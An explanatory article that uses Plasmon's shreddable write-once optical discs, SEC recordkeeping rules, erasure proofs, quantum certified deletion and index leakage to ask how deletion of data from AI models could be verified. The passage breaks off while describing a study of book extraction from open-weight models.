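# Deleting data and capabilities from AI systems: what write-once archives can and cannot teach about verification

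## How does a compliant write-once archive keep and destroy a record?

Write-once storage, or WORM ("write once, read many"), lets a computer record data once and read it any number of times, but not rewrite it. Brokers, drug companies and government offices have used write-once media since the 1980s for records that may later serve as evidence, because nobody can quietly alter a trade confirmation or a test result once it is on the disc.

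Many business records have a retention period, during which a firm must keep them. After that the firm may want to delete them, and privacy law may require it to, which is a problem if the storage is permanent. In 2005 the British company Plasmon began selling a compliant write-once disc, meant to meet both needs. No drive could rewrite its contents, but a special command, the shred operation, could destroy a single record and leave the rest of the disc intact.

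AI developers now face a similar demand. A court, regulator or customer may want them to remove certain data or a dangerous ability from a model already in use, and to prove that they did. Plasmon's disc looks like a precedent because it combines tamper-proof records with irreversible destruction. Whether the precedent applies to AI depends on what happens on the disc, and on which parts of the process rely on physics, on software or on the people who control the software.

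### Phase-change recording and the three kinds of disc

Plasmon's disc uses the Ultra Density Optical (UDO) format, which came to market in November 2003. The first discs held 30 GB, sat in a protective cartridge and worked with a blue-violet laser similar to a Blu-ray player's. Their recording layer is a phase-change material, a solid whose atoms can be either regularly ordered (crystalline) or disordered (amorphous). The two forms reflect light differently, so a drive can distinguish them.

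The drive writes by heating tiny spots with its laser. On a rewritable disc, a short, strong pulse melts the spot, which then cools too fast for crystals to form and stays amorphous. Gentler, steadier heating erases the spot by letting the material crystallise again. The technical standard for the second generation of discs, Ecma International's *Data Interchange on 130 mm Rewritable and Write Once Read Many Ultra* (2007), caps the writing pulses at 12 milliwatts and the steady erasing beam at 7. Writing leaves a track of marks and spaces, and each boundary between them represents a binary one. The drive reads the track by following it with a beam of about half a milliwatt and measuring the reflected light.

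The same drives could handle all three kinds of UDO disc. A rewritable disc could be erased and recorded again up to 10,000 times, according to the specification in CDRinfo's drive review, *Plasmon UDO30D-SE* (2005). It suited small offices and archives not subject to any particular regulation. A true write-once disc used a different phase-change layer, and recording on it "permanently alters the molecular structure" of the medium, a phrase that appears in both the review and Plasmon's marketing. It typically held medical, financial and industrial documents that an organisation had to keep for decades. The compliant write-once disc was just as permanent but added the shred operation, for classes of document that require physical disposal. It cost $65, between the $60 write-once disc and the $70 rewritable one, according to CDRinfo's *Plasmon Launches Compliant Write Once UDO media* (2005).

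Buyers had reason to want the middle option because they faced risks from "both non and over-compliance", as Nigel Street, then Plasmon's chief executive, put it in IDM's *Plasmon introduces 'data shredding' compliant media* (2005). A firm that deletes a record too early breaks the retention rules, while one that keeps everything for ever holds personal data it no longer has grounds to hold, and old papers that an opponent in a lawsuit can demand to see. True write-once discs were poorly suited to managing the second risk. HP, which sold both UDO and tape products, advised customers in a white paper of about 2004 to choose disk-based write-once systems if they needed automatic deletion at the end of the retention period, and UDO for other strengths, such as a life of up to 50 years.

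A court or an administrative authority can order the removal of information from write-once optical media. *Electronic imaging*, a technical report in the catalogue of Senegal's standards body, ASN, sets out procedures for carrying out such orders and documenting each removal.

Plasmon, which invented the product, sold it for only a short time before creditors closed the company in November 2008. Alliance Storage Technologies, a Colorado company, bought Plasmon's assets two months later.

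### The shred operation, step by step

A compliant write-once archive consists of discs, drives that run on built-in software called firmware, and an archive application, which files and retrieves documents. When a firm stores a document, the application has the drive write it into sectors, the smallest areas the drive can address. A UDO sector holds 8 KB of the user's data, so a one-megabyte scanned page fills 128 sectors. The application also tracks the retention period.

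According to *Compliant Destruction*, a chapter from a guide to managing records, a record is due for destruction only when its retention period has ended and no hold applies to it. A legal hold is an order to keep records past their retention period, for instance because someone has sued the firm and the records may be evidence.

If no hold applies to the record, the application issues the shred command for the sectors that contain it. The drive then turns the whole area that the file occupied crystalline, including both marks and spaces. CDRinfo explains that a drive reads data from differences in reflectivity, and an area in a single state has none. The records on either side keep their marks. Finally, the deletion is entered in an audit trail, a log of what the system did and when. Brian Garrett, an analyst at Enterprise Strategy Group Lab, considered this combination of destruction and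 logging a major advantage over the disk-based systems of the time.

Since software starts all this, a reader could easily take shredding for ordinary deletion, in which a computer drops a file from its index and leaves the contents in place until something else overwrites them. That would be a mistake. The shred operation changes the material itself. Once the pattern of marks has gone, no later command can work out where the marks were, and only another copy of the record could bring it back. The destruction is physically irreversible. What Plasmon left to the application was the decision to destroy. (Some other storage systems rely on cryptographic erasure, which destroys the key to encrypted data and leaves the scrambled data where they are.)

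IT Pro's *Plasmon UDO Desktop Drive*, written at the time, reports that makers of archive software were adding the ability to "mark individual sectors as deleted without having to rewrite the media". On its own, this could mean that the software only flags the record as deleted in an index. More likely, the software records the deletion and the drive physically destroys the data, which would fit Plasmon's account. Customers would still have had good reason to check whether a given program triggered the physical destruction or only set a flag.

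Plasmon said that, unlike the erase pass on a magnetic disk, the shred operation "leaves no residual traces of previously written data". CDRinfo and IDM both printed the sentence in nearly the same words, so the two reports count as one source, the vendor. Neither mentions a laboratory test.

The nearest published figure is for a different operation, erasing rewritable discs. Ecma International has testers record a regular pattern, erase it with a single pass of steady laser light and measure what is left. The signal must drop by 28 decibels, to about a twenty-fifth of its original amplitude. The signal from a fresh recording of the same pattern must exceed the noise by 44 decibels. A disc that only just met both requirements would therefore still show a remnant 16 decibels above the noise, or roughly six times the noise's amplitude.

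The figure shows that a phase-change layer can pass an official erasure test and still keep a measurable trace, so someone would have to establish the claim of "no residual traces" by experiment. The measurement detected only one known frequency in a repeating test pattern, which is far easier than recovering a document. Plasmon may also have used more power or more passes for shredding than a drive uses for erasing.

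The disc itself offers little protection against a decision to shred a record too early. Neither launch report describes an expiry date on the disc that the drive would check before shredding a record. Plasmon added support for the new discs to customers' existing drives through a firmware upgrade, and the makers of archive software then had to build the shred function into their programs. Claus Egge of the research firm IDC, whom IDM quotes, wanted all major storage applications to support it.

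According to the published descriptions, a shred command that arrived a year early would destroy the record as thoroughly as one that arrived on time. IT Pro gives a data protection request, which has nothing to do with expiry, as a reason for shredding. If nobody issues the command when the record expires, the record stays readable for as long as the disc lasts. Under this arrangement, called application-level control, software rather than the medium determines when a record may be destroyed, so the archive's timekeeping is only as trustworthy as the application and its administrators.

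### The drive's part in write-once storage

For true write-once discs, the 2007 standard ECMA-380 relies on both the material and the drive to protect a record. Ecma International, the standards body in Geneva that publishes it, requires a material on which nobody can erase written marks and any attempt to modify them is detectable. The drive matters because a laser can still fire at a sector a second time and spoil what is there.

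The drive protects each written sector with a flag, a simple repeating tone recorded in a small gap in front of the sector. It records the flag after writing the sector and reading it back to verify it. Before any later write, the drive checks the gap and, if it finds the flag, cancels the write before it reaches the data. The binding part of the standard also forbids erasing sectors on write-once discs and writing again to a sector that already holds data.

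Annex U contains advisory guidelines on this for people who build drives and systems. Under these guidelines, the drive should identify the type of disc when someone inserts the cartridge, using a sensor hole in the case and data on the disc, and enable or disable commands accordingly. It should also check each sector for earlier writing. Builders should disallow commands that could alter written data, such as the Erase command in SCSI, the command set a computer uses to control the drive. A drive whose maker ignored both the annex and the binding rules could probably ruin a sector, but could not restore it to blank.

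Both kinds of write-once disc depend on firmware that rejects certain commands, but the compliant disc's firmware allows one destructive command.

ECMA-380 does not cover that command or any other shred operation, and it has no test for a shredded sector. It defines two types of disc, rewritable and write-once, and a single bit on each disc identifies which type it is. The standard for the first generation dates from 2003, two years before the compliant disc appeared. A manufacturer could have used a spare byte for "special controller modes" to identify a shreddable disc, but nothing in the text connects that byte with shredding. An outside engineer could therefore look up in a public document how a UDO disc protects a record, but had to rely on Plasmon's account of how it destroys one.

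Under the same standard, a drive that finds a faulty sector during verification writes the data again in a spare area and records the new address in a defect list. Ecma's guidelines suggest abandoning a sector once more than 152 of its 9,424 bytes are defective, so an abandoned sector may still hold more than 98 per cent of its contents. If compliant discs handled faults in this way, a shred operation that overwrote only the file's current address would have left a nearly complete earlier copy of that sector behind. A thorough operation also has to use the defect list to find and destroy abandoned sectors, a practical difficulty that the launch reports do not mention.

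### The US rule on brokers' records

Much of the demand for write-once archives came from regulation. The best-known example is Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which governs how broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, preserve their records. Firms must keep many of these records, including business communications, for three years, and others for longer. In 1997 the SEC amended paragraph (f) of the rule to let firms keep the records electronically, but only in a "non-rewriteable, non-erasable format".

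Firms then asked whether this required them to use optical discs and similar media. The SEC's *Electronic Storage of Broker-Dealer Records* (2003) allowed ordinary magnetic disks, which any computer can rewrite, if hardware and software codes built into the system prevented anyone from altering or erasing a record during its retention period. In the systems vendors had described to the SEC, nobody could turn these codes off. One method stored an expiry date with each record and blocked deletion until that date.

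The SEC did not accept systems that merely reduce the risk of a change. Passwords and approval procedures are insufficient because someone with the right password can still erase the record. Digital fingerprints, short codes that software computes from a record's contents, are also insufficient because they show that somebody has changed the record but cannot restore the original.

It is unclear whether a shreddable disc passes this test. Its material prevents rewriting, but a shred command issued before the retention period ends would erase a record that the firm must keep. By the SEC's reasoning, the answer should depend on whether the block on early shredding is built into the system or can be lifted by an administrator. The word "compliant" in the product's name does not settle this. HP warned its customers that it is "erroneous" to call a hardware or software product legally compliant,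 since with few exceptions the law applies to an organisation's systems and processes. It added that nobody submits hardware for verification of compliance.

The remaining duties in the 2003 interpretation all favour keeping records. Senior managers should approve how a system is set up to hold records for their required periods. A record that enters the system without an expiry date should, as a prudent default, stay there permanently. If a subpoena or another legal duty requires a firm to keep records beyond the normal period, the firm must prevent their deletion, and its storage system must allow the extension. After the retention period, records "may be deleted", which frees the space for reuse, but the SEC does not require firms to delete them under this rule and sets no test for whether a deleted record is really gone. Satisfying the rule therefore shows that an archive can keep records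 but not that it has destroyed any.

Brokers had long seen write-once records as an unnecessary expense with little benefit, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The SEC (2022) gave them the alternative of using a system in which people can modify or delete records, so long as the system can recreate the original. The alternative meets the objection that the SEC raised against fingerprints in 2003, because the original survives the change. Write-once storage remains an option, but broker-dealers that did not stay with it had to comply with the alternative from May 2023. The SEC's *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025) presents the alternative as an update for two decades of advances in recordkeeping technology.

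The SEC calls this alternative an audit trail, but it differs from the log on Plasmon's discs, which was meant to confirm that a record had gone. The SEC's audit trail must contain enough information to restore the record, so a deletion during the retention period removes the record from everyday use without destroying it. If SEC staff ask for such a record, the firm must provide both the record and its audit trail in a reasonably usable electronic format.

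### Terms for AI models

The comparison with AI replaces the disc with a trained model. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. A training record is one item in the model's training data, such as a web page, a photograph or a patient's file.

Training a large model can take months, and developers save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints, from which they can resume training or build a different version. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller and more specialised set of data, to change its behaviour or improve it at a particular task. A deployed model is one that people or other programs use, either through the developer's servers or as a file of weights on their own machines. Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an original model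 so that it acquires the original's abilities, which requires neither the original model's weights nor its training records.

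## What can a proof of deletion prove?

An archive can show that it still has a record by producing it. When the record goes in, software computes its digital fingerprint, or hash, and someone outside the archive keeps a copy of the hash. Later, that person recomputes the hash from the file the archive produces. If the two hashes match, the file is the original record, because nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash.

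This works for large archives too. Software can build a Merkle tree by hashing the records' hashes in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single value remains. Anyone who holds that value can check a record among a million with about 20 further hashes. *WORM-SEAL* (Li, Ma and Li, 2009) keeps the value inside tamper-resistant hardware so that an administrator cannot quietly replace it.

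Hsu and Ong (2004), in *Fossilization*, pointed out that an insider can hide a retained record without touching it, by altering the index that searches rely on. An auditor therefore also needs evidence that no other matching record exists. This negative claim is the harder part of proving retention, but it concerns one known collection, and trusted hardware can log everything that enters it. A claim of deletion, by contrast, covers every place where a copy might be, including backup tapes, an employee's laptop and another company's servers.

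### Why messages cannot rule out a copy

Suppose that the holder of a file says it is gone, and a verifier has to judge this from whatever the holder sends. The case against any such proof rests on three premises:

1. Anyone who can read a digital file can copy it exactly, and copying leaves no mark on the file.
2. A holder who has put a copy aside can still carry out the whole deletion procedure on the original. Such a holder can therefore send every message that an honest deleter can send.
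3. A verifier who has only the messages must reach the same verdict whenever the messages are the same.

Someone who keeps a hidden copy can therefore pass any test that an honest deleter can. A longer certificate or a random challenge makes no difference, because the cheater can answer it by deleting one copy and keeping another. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) treats this as obvious for ordinary digital data, since a copy of an encrypted file is as good as the original once the key becomes available.

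This conclusion does not rule out other evidence of deletion, such as a search of the site or testimony from staff, and it does not make every deletion claim doubtful. But anyone who wants a proof from messages has to reject one of the argument's premises or settle for proving something weaker.

### Filling a small memory with random data

A hidden copy has to be stored somewhere. Perito and Tsudik used this fact in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010) to clean cheap devices that have a small memory of known size, such as wireless sensors. They wanted to remove malicious code before installing an update, and were not considering archives of records.

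In the basic protocol, the verifier generates enough random bits to fill the device's writable memory and sends them to the device. The device writes them into its memory, overwriting the old contents. It reads the bits back and returns them only after the last one has arrived. If the returned bits match, the verifier accepts that the old contents are gone. The routines for receiving and sending are stored in a small read-only memory because the random data overwrite everything else.

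This proof of secure erasure relies on a counting argument. If the memory holds n bits and the device secretly keeps k bits of its old contents, only n − k bits are left for storing the challenge. The memory can then be in at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ different states when the device answers. Each state produces one answer, so the device can give at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ different answers. The verifier chose the challenge from 2ⁿ equally likely strings, so the probability of a correct answer is at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ ÷ 2ⁿ, or 2⁻ᵏ. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, use the same kind of counting in a formal proof.

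A device that keeps ten old bits has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing. If it keeps 128 bits (16 bytes), the chance is below 1 in 10³⁸. Compression does not help because random data have no pattern, and a faster processor does not help because the bound does not depend on speed. The bound is weak only when the device keeps very few old bits, since a device that keeps one could pass half the time.

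The device must receive the whole challenge before it answers, because otherwise it could echo each bit and store none of them. In *Deleting Secret Data with Public Verifiability*, Hao, Clarke and Zorzo raise this objection to a similar scheme for ordinary disks, in which the disk has to return the patterns it was told to write.

Returning the entire memory is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also let the device send back a short authentication code computed over the random data. An ordinary hash would be unsafe because the device could compute it as the data arrived and discard the data. Their code requires a secret key, which is the last bits of the challenge, so the device cannot start computing until it has stored the rest. This version relies on the cryptographic strength of the code as well as on the counting argument. On a sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the random data took about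 59 seconds, and computing the fastest of three codes took another 28 seconds.

Checking a sample of the memory is cheaper still. If old code occupies 51 of 5,120 blocks and the verifier tests 512 at random, the formula in the paper gives a detection probability of about 99.4 per cent. (The paper prints 99.94, apparently a slip.)

A proof of deletion depends on the verifier knowing how much memory the device has. An extra memory chip would break the proof, and Perito and Tsudik accept that no software check can succeed against altered hardware. The device must also have no outside help while the protocol runs. Otherwise, as Bursuc and colleagues note, a second machine could trivially defeat the protocol by storing the challenge and supplying the answer. Perito and Tsudik suggested jamming the device's radio to prevent this.

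Bursuc and colleagues time the device's answers instead of jamming its communications. After the device stores the random data, the verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks, one at a time, and rejects any answer that arrives too late to have come from the device itself. If the memory has m blocks and the device has held back k bits, the device passes r rounds with probability at most (1 − 1/m)ʳ + 2⁻ᵏ. This bound falls as the device holds back more bits.

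This protection against distant helpers slows the proof down. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), ran seven protocols on three small microcontrollers. With 71 timed rounds, the protocols of Bursuc and colleagues guaranteed that 90 per cent of the memory was erased, with a one-in-a-thousand chance that cheating would go undetected. Guaranteeing 99 per cent would take hundreds of rounds. On one device, clearing just 8 KB took 23 seconds with Perito and Tsudik's protocol and 30 with its timed version, mostly because of the Bluetooth link.

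Even a perfect run proves only that the tested device no longer holds the old data, which it could have transmitted an hour earlier. In the model that Bursuc and colleagues use, the distant helper has unlimited memory, and nothing in the proof requires it to erase anything. The proof is good enough for removing malicious code, since a virus stored somewhere else no longer controls the sensor, but not for removing a secret. For that, a verifier would have to run the test on every machine that the data could have reached, which is much harder for the networked machines of an AI data centre than for a sensor.

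### What drives report after an erase command

Usually, a user sends a delete command and the storage system replies "success" or "failure", with no challenge to test whether the data is gone. Hao and colleagues call this a "one-bit-return" protocol, because the reply carries a single bit. In their view, the same protocol underlies the delete button in Windows, programs that overwrite files, and security chips that destroy encryption keys. The user has no easy way to check the reply and has to trust it.

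Researchers can test how far the answer deserves that trust by taking drives apart. For *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Wei, Grupp and colleagues collected 12 solid-state drives (SSDs), which store data on flash memory chips. They filled the drives with a recognisable 88-byte pattern, issued the built-in erase command, then removed the chips and read them directly with equipment that cost $1,000 to build.

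| What happened | Number of drives |
|---|---|
| Did not support the erase command | 4 |
| Encrypted its data, so the chips could not show whether the erasure had worked | 1 |
| Erased everything reliably | 4 |
| Worked only shortly after a firmware reset, and otherwise reported failure correctly | 2 |
| Reported success with all the data still in place | 1 |

A computer could still open the file system on the drive in the last row. The sample is small and the drives are old, so the proportions are weak evidence about products on sale now. Still, the test shows that a manufacturer shipped a drive that falsely reported success, so its owner could not have relied on that report alone.

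Ordinary use of an SSD also leaves old versions of files scattered across its chips. Flash memory cannot rewrite data in place, so the drive's controller writes each new version somewhere else and leaves the old one until it clears a whole block. Wei and colleagues saved 1,000 small files on a drive and found up to 16 stale copies of some of them. The drives they tested contained 6 to 25 per cent more flash than their advertised capacity, and users cannot address that extra space.

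Overwriting an entire drive twice usually removed everything, but about 1 GB of data remained on one drive after 20 passes. None of the techniques for erasing a single file worked. Plasmon's compliant disc promised this kind of selective erasure for individual records.

Researchers dispute how thoroughly overwriting removes data from older magnetic disks. Hao and colleagues cite an earlier conclusion that no number of passes can guarantee complete removal, because a laboratory might read faint physical traces. Wei and colleagues, who had worked with several government agencies, knew of no public demonstration of bulk data recovery from an overwritten hard disk. The two positions are compatible, because the lack of a public demonstration doesn't prove that the traces are unreadable.

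Until recently, the design of SSDs hindered even a simple check for leftover data. Suhler (2024), in *Storage Sanitization Recent Evolution*, explains that some erase operations invalidate the drive's error-correcting codes, so any later attempt to read the drive fails. The group behind NVM Express, a widely used SSD standard, has now approved a remedy. After a successful erasure, the drive enters a special state in which it returns whatever is on the chips, including errors, and a tester can search that output for the old data.

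The new feature gives a verifier far more than one bit, but the verifier must still trust the drive's own firmware, which carries out both the erasure and the reading. Faulty firmware could get both wrong, and malicious firmware could return invented data. The standard also permits the drive to return different data each time it reads the same spot, so that testers cannot learn the manufacturer's trade secrets about reliability. Suhler (2025) adds that the check cannot cover areas that the drive no longer assigns to any address. Customers also worry about errors in the software that issues the command and mistakes by the technician who runs it, and some destroy the device.

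Some discarded drives still hold data. *Page-Overwrite Data Sanitization in 3D NAND Flash* (2025) cites a finding by Blancco Technology Group that 42 per cent of used SSDs sold on eBay as "sanitized" held recoverable data. Blancco sells erasure software, so it has an interest in the result. The figure also doesn't separate drives with a defective erase command from drives whose owners used an unsuitable method.

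### Signed commitments to delete

Hao and colleagues accept that software cannot verify a successful deletion. They propose making a *failed* deletion verifiable instead.

Their system uses a tamper-resistant chip and an ordinary disk. The chip generates a public key, which it uses to encrypt the user's data, and a matching private key, which decrypts the data and is supposed never to leave the chip. The disk holds only encrypted data. To delete the data, the chip overwrites the private key, which is a form of cryptographic erasure. It then returns a statement, signed with a permanent key of its own, that it has deleted the private key matching that public key.

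If the private key turns up later, anyone can check that it matches the public key in the signed statement, and can check the chip's signature using information the manufacturer publishes. Together, the key and the statement show that the chip did not do what it certified, and the user can claim compensation under the service agreement. A security researcher who finds a flaw in the chip can demonstrate it by publishing a short string of data.

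Deleting the key achieves nothing if the encryption was rigged from the start. A manufacturer under pressure from an intelligence agency could make the chip compress the data before encrypting it and use the space saved to hide a copy of the decryption key that only the agency can read. The encrypted file would still have the expected length and decrypt normally. The design therefore includes an audit function that lets the user check that one particular encryption followed the published method, without exposing the private key. On a prototype smart card, an audit took about 11 seconds and a deletion took less than one.

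A dishonest owner could fake the evidence by breaking into the chip and copying the private key before ordering its deletion. Hao and colleagues reply that such an owner would still have shown that a chip advertised as tamper-resistant was not. They recommend accounting for this risk when setting compensation.

The more serious weakness is that the commitment can't be enforced until the key becomes public, so someone who keeps the key and uses it in private never creates the evidence. That may not matter much for a chip manufacturer, which has no use for its customers' data and a lot to lose from a public failure. But a company forced to delete valuable data has a reason to keep a copy and hide it. In that case, the signed statement works much like a sworn one, by increasing the penalty for getting caught.

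Hao and colleagues also exclude cases where a user has secretly stored an unencrypted copy elsewhere. They say such a copy defeats every method that deletes data by deleting a key, which is another instance of the argument from copying.

### A sealed witness inside the archive

On Plasmon's disc, an application and its administrators decided when to destroy a record. *Strong WORM* (Sion, 2008) describes a design for a write-once archive that takes this decision away from them, and Sion's patent application, *Method And Apparatus For Tamper-proof Write-once-read-many Computer Storage* (2010), gives the details.

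The attacker in Sion's design is an insider with full administrative rights and physical access to the machines, perhaps an administrator whose boss wants an email deleted. In an archive that depends on software, this person can copy everything on a disk except the email onto an identical disk and swap the two. Disks often fail and need replacing, so the swap attracts no attention. Checksums do not help, because the insider can get the keys that protect them and compute new checksums.

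Sion adds a secure coprocessor, a small computer in a tamper-resistant case that has its own clock and wipes its memory if someone physically attacks it. The case traps heat, which limits the coprocessor to roughly a tenth of the speed of an ordinary processor. The coprocessor therefore takes part only in writing and deleting records, while the main server handles all reading. This arrangement lets a single coprocessor support more than 2,500 transactions a second.

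The coprocessor gives each new record the next serial number and signs that number twice, once with the retention period and other attributes and once with a hash of the record's contents. Because the numbers have no gaps, a missing record is easy to notice. Anyone who asks the server for a record should get the intact record with valid signatures, a signed proof that the record has expired, or a signed proof that its number was never used. If the server can produce none of these, it has lost or altered something.

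The coprocessor also handles expiry. It keeps a list of records sorted by expiry date and sets an alarm for the next one. When the alarm goes off and no legal hold applies, it starts the shredding method the user chose when storing the record. It then signs the record's serial number with a key reserved for deletions, and the server stores that signature in place of the record's entry. Users of the server cannot call the delete function, so an administrator who wanted a record shredded early would have to break into the sealed hardware. Only an authorised party with signed credentials can impose a legal hold, and only the party that imposed it can lift it.

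Sion also wanted deletion to leave no hint that a record had ever existed, which conflicts with keeping a permanent certificate for each deleted record. The design reduces this conflict. Once every record below a certain number has expired, the server can replace the certificates for those records with a single signed statement of the lowest surviving record number.

The signature on a deletion shows that the record was due for destruction and that the sealed hardware ordered its deletion. That is good evidence that the deletion was rightful, but much weaker evidence that the contents are gone. The patent application does not discuss the shredding of the disk itself, so if a drive's erase command is faulty, the data could survive despite a valid certificate. The main server, which Sion assumes to be untrustworthy, also wrote the record to disk and handled every request to read it, so an administrator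 could have copied it at any time during the retention period.

This gap is tolerable for a broker's archive, because the main danger there is an employee who wants a record to disappear, and Sion's hardware defends against that. A regulator who orders a company to delete data has to worry about an employee who wants to keep it, and the coprocessor offers very little protection against that person.

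### Why quantum data are different

Ordinary data can always be copied, but no machine can copy an unknown quantum state (the no-cloning principle). Broadbent and Islam use this principle to build an encryption scheme with certified deletion, in which the recipient of an encrypted message can prove that they have given up any chance of reading it.

They compare it to a locked safe. Suppose Alice gives Bob a safe but not the key. If Bob returns the safe unopened, Alice knows that he cannot read the contents, even if he gets the key the next day. An ordinary encrypted file doesn't give her that assurance, because Bob can return it and keep a copy.

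The scheme replaces the safe with a row of qubits, the basic units of quantum information. Alice stores a random bit in each qubit using one of two encodings, and keeps secret which encoding each qubit uses. Bob can read a bit by measuring its qubit in the matching encoding, but measuring in the other encoding gives him a random result and destroys the bit. Alice derives a mask for her message from the bits stored in one of the encodings. The qubits in that encoding might be called message qubits, and the rest serve as check qubits.

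To delete the message, Bob measures all the qubits, including the message qubits, in the encoding used for the check qubits. He sends Alice the results, an ordinary string of zeros and ones, and she compares them with the bits she stored in the check qubits. If they agree, apart from a few errors that she allows for noise, she accepts the deletion. Bob's measurement has destroyed the bits in the message qubits, so he can't recover the message even with the full key.

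Bob cannot leave the message qubits out of the deletion because he doesn't know which ones they are. Any attempt to learn or preserve their contents disturbs some of the check qubits. Broadbent and Islam make this precise with an uncertainty relation. For n qubits, Bob's uncertainties about the measurement results in the two encodings, in bits, must add up to at least n. To produce a convincing certificate, he needs low uncertainty about the check encoding, so his uncertainty about the bits that mask the message must be high. The proof holds regardless of Bob's computing power.

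Alice and Bob need only relatively simple equipment, because they just prepare and measure single qubits. But Bob has to keep the qubits intact for as long as he wants to hold the message, and Alice may release the key only after he has sent the certificate. If he had the key while he still held the qubits, he could read the message without disturbing them and then produce a valid certificate. The scheme therefore certifies that someone who has never read the data can no longer read it.

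That limits its use for privacy law, which Broadbent and Islam mention as an application. An organisation that holds personal data usually wants to use them, so it would need homomorphic encryption, a way to compute on data while they stay encrypted. Broadbent and Islam left this for future work. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) considers a customer who uploads encrypted data to a quantum cloud server, and examines whether a sender with only ordinary communication lines could use such a scheme.

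According to *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022), Khurana and Bartusek have since constructed homomorphic encryption schemes with certified deletion. After a successful deletion, the message stays hidden even from an opponent with unlimited computing power.

None of this can be applied retroactively to an ordinary file. Encoding the file in qubits does not remove copies that people have already made, and anyone who decrypts the quantum version gets ordinary data that they can copy freely. The certificate therefore cannot prove that a company no longer has data it has already read.

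## Does destroying a training record remove what the model learned from it?

A company may destroy every copy of a record after software has already computed something else from it, such as a search index or a trained model. A derived structure is anything that was computed from records and can still reveal them. Destroying the records leaves it intact. This problem arose in archives years before it arose in AI development.

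### The index that outlives its documents

By 2006 most write-once archives ran on ordinary magnetic disks and used software to enforce the write-once rule. Once a file expired, the archive could destroy it by overwriting it several times. Mitra and Winslett pointed out in *Secure Deletion from Inverted Indexes on Compliance Storage* (2006) that overwriting a file leaves the search index unchanged.

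Search software typically uses an inverted index, which resembles the index at the back of a book. Each word has a list of the documents that contain it, and the software numbers the documents in the order they arrive. Mitra and Winslett use this small example:

| Word | Documents that contain it |
|---|---|
| Query | 1, 3, 11, 17, 36 |
| Data | 3, 9, 31 |
| Base | 3, 19 |
| Worm | 7, 36 |
| Index | 3 |

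If the archive destroys document 3, anyone who scans the lists for the number 3 will still find it under Data, Base and Index, and learn that the document contained those words. (The number also appears under Query, which the paper's discussion omits.) When the index covers every word, scanning recovers the document's whole vocabulary, but not the word order. The vocabulary is often enough to infer what the document was about.

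Blanking out every 3 in the lists would still leak information, because the lists are in numerical order and the position of each blank shows roughly which document it belonged to. A blank between 4 and 6 can only have been document 5. In the example, the blank under Query would fall between 1 and 11, and if document 3 is the only deleted document in that range, the blank must be its entry. Blanking is also slow. Mitra and Winslett estimate that a disk would need about 750 milliseconds to remove a document with 100 keywords, because it would have to find and rewrite a separate block for each keyword.

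They define two levels of secure deletion. Their attacker can read every file on the system and knows the deleted document's number and dates, but has no old backups or logs. Let d be the deleted document and R the set of words that the attacker reconstructs for it. The deletion is strongly secure if, for every word w:

P(w ∈ d | w ∈ R) = P(w ∈ d)

P(w ∈ d | w ∉ R) = P(w ∈ d)

The right-hand side is the probability that the document contained the word, as judged by someone who has not seen the reconstruction. The left-hand side is the same probability as judged by someone who knows whether the word appears in the reconstruction. If the chance that the document contained "merger" was one in fifty beforehand, it must still be one in fifty after the attacker finds "merger" in R. An untouched index fails this condition because an attacker who finds "merger" in R can be certain that the document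 contained it.

Deletion is only weakly secure if it does no more than stop an attacker from proving that the document contained a particular set of words, because the attacker may still be able to make a very good guess.

An archive could achieve strongly secure deletion by copying every affected list without the deleted document's number and then destroying the old lists. The new index would be the same whatever the document had contained, so it could not reveal anything about the document. Mitra and Winslett consider this impractical because each deletion would mean copying many lists. The storage devices also require an expiry date for each file when it is created, and nobody can know then when the first document on a list will expire.

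Destroying an encryption key doesn't fully solve the problem either. In a design by Zhu and Hsu, documents that expire together form a group. The archive encrypts their index entries with a shared key and destroys the key on the expiry date. The document numbers become unreadable, but each entry still has a pointer to its key, so an attacker can list all the words that appeared in the group. If the list includes "Martha Stewart", "Ralph" and "ImClone", the attacker might guess that a single email contained all three.

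Mitra and Winslett's own design merges the lists of 100 or more words and encrypts the code that identifies each entry's word. Once the key is gone, an attacker knows only that document 3 contained some word from the merged list. This is still only weakly secure, and a careless choice of words can undo it. If the merged list consists of car names, an attacker can still tell that the document mentioned a car. Two years later, *Deleting index entries from compliance storage* (Mitra, Winslett and Borisov, 2008) still described deleting a document as relatively simple and removing its index entries as much harder.

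### Why weights are harder to clean than an index

Unlike an index, a model's weights have no separate entry for each document. A language model learns by predicting its training text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each batch of text, the training software compares the predictions with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual tokens more likely.

One training record can change a large share of a model's weights, and each later record changes those weights again, starting from the values the earlier ones left. By the end of training, no weight is the product of a single record. To subtract one record's contribution exactly, a developer would have to know how that record changed the effect of every later one.

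Some simpler models avoid this difficulty. A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps its training examples and gives each new case the label of the most similar one. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, call removal from such a model trivial, because the developer only has to delete the example.

### How much text the weights retain

A model has memorised a passage if its weights store the passage in some form. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce it. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, stresses the difference because nobody can extract everything a model has memorised. Researchers still tend to measure memorisation by extraction, usually requiring a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A shorter match may just be a common phrase, and a match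 of any length is not evidence of memorisation if the prompt supplied the text.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 titles that circulated through file-sharing and that Meta and others used for training. For each book, the researchers took a stretch of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They then moved ten characters forward and repeated this until the end of the book.

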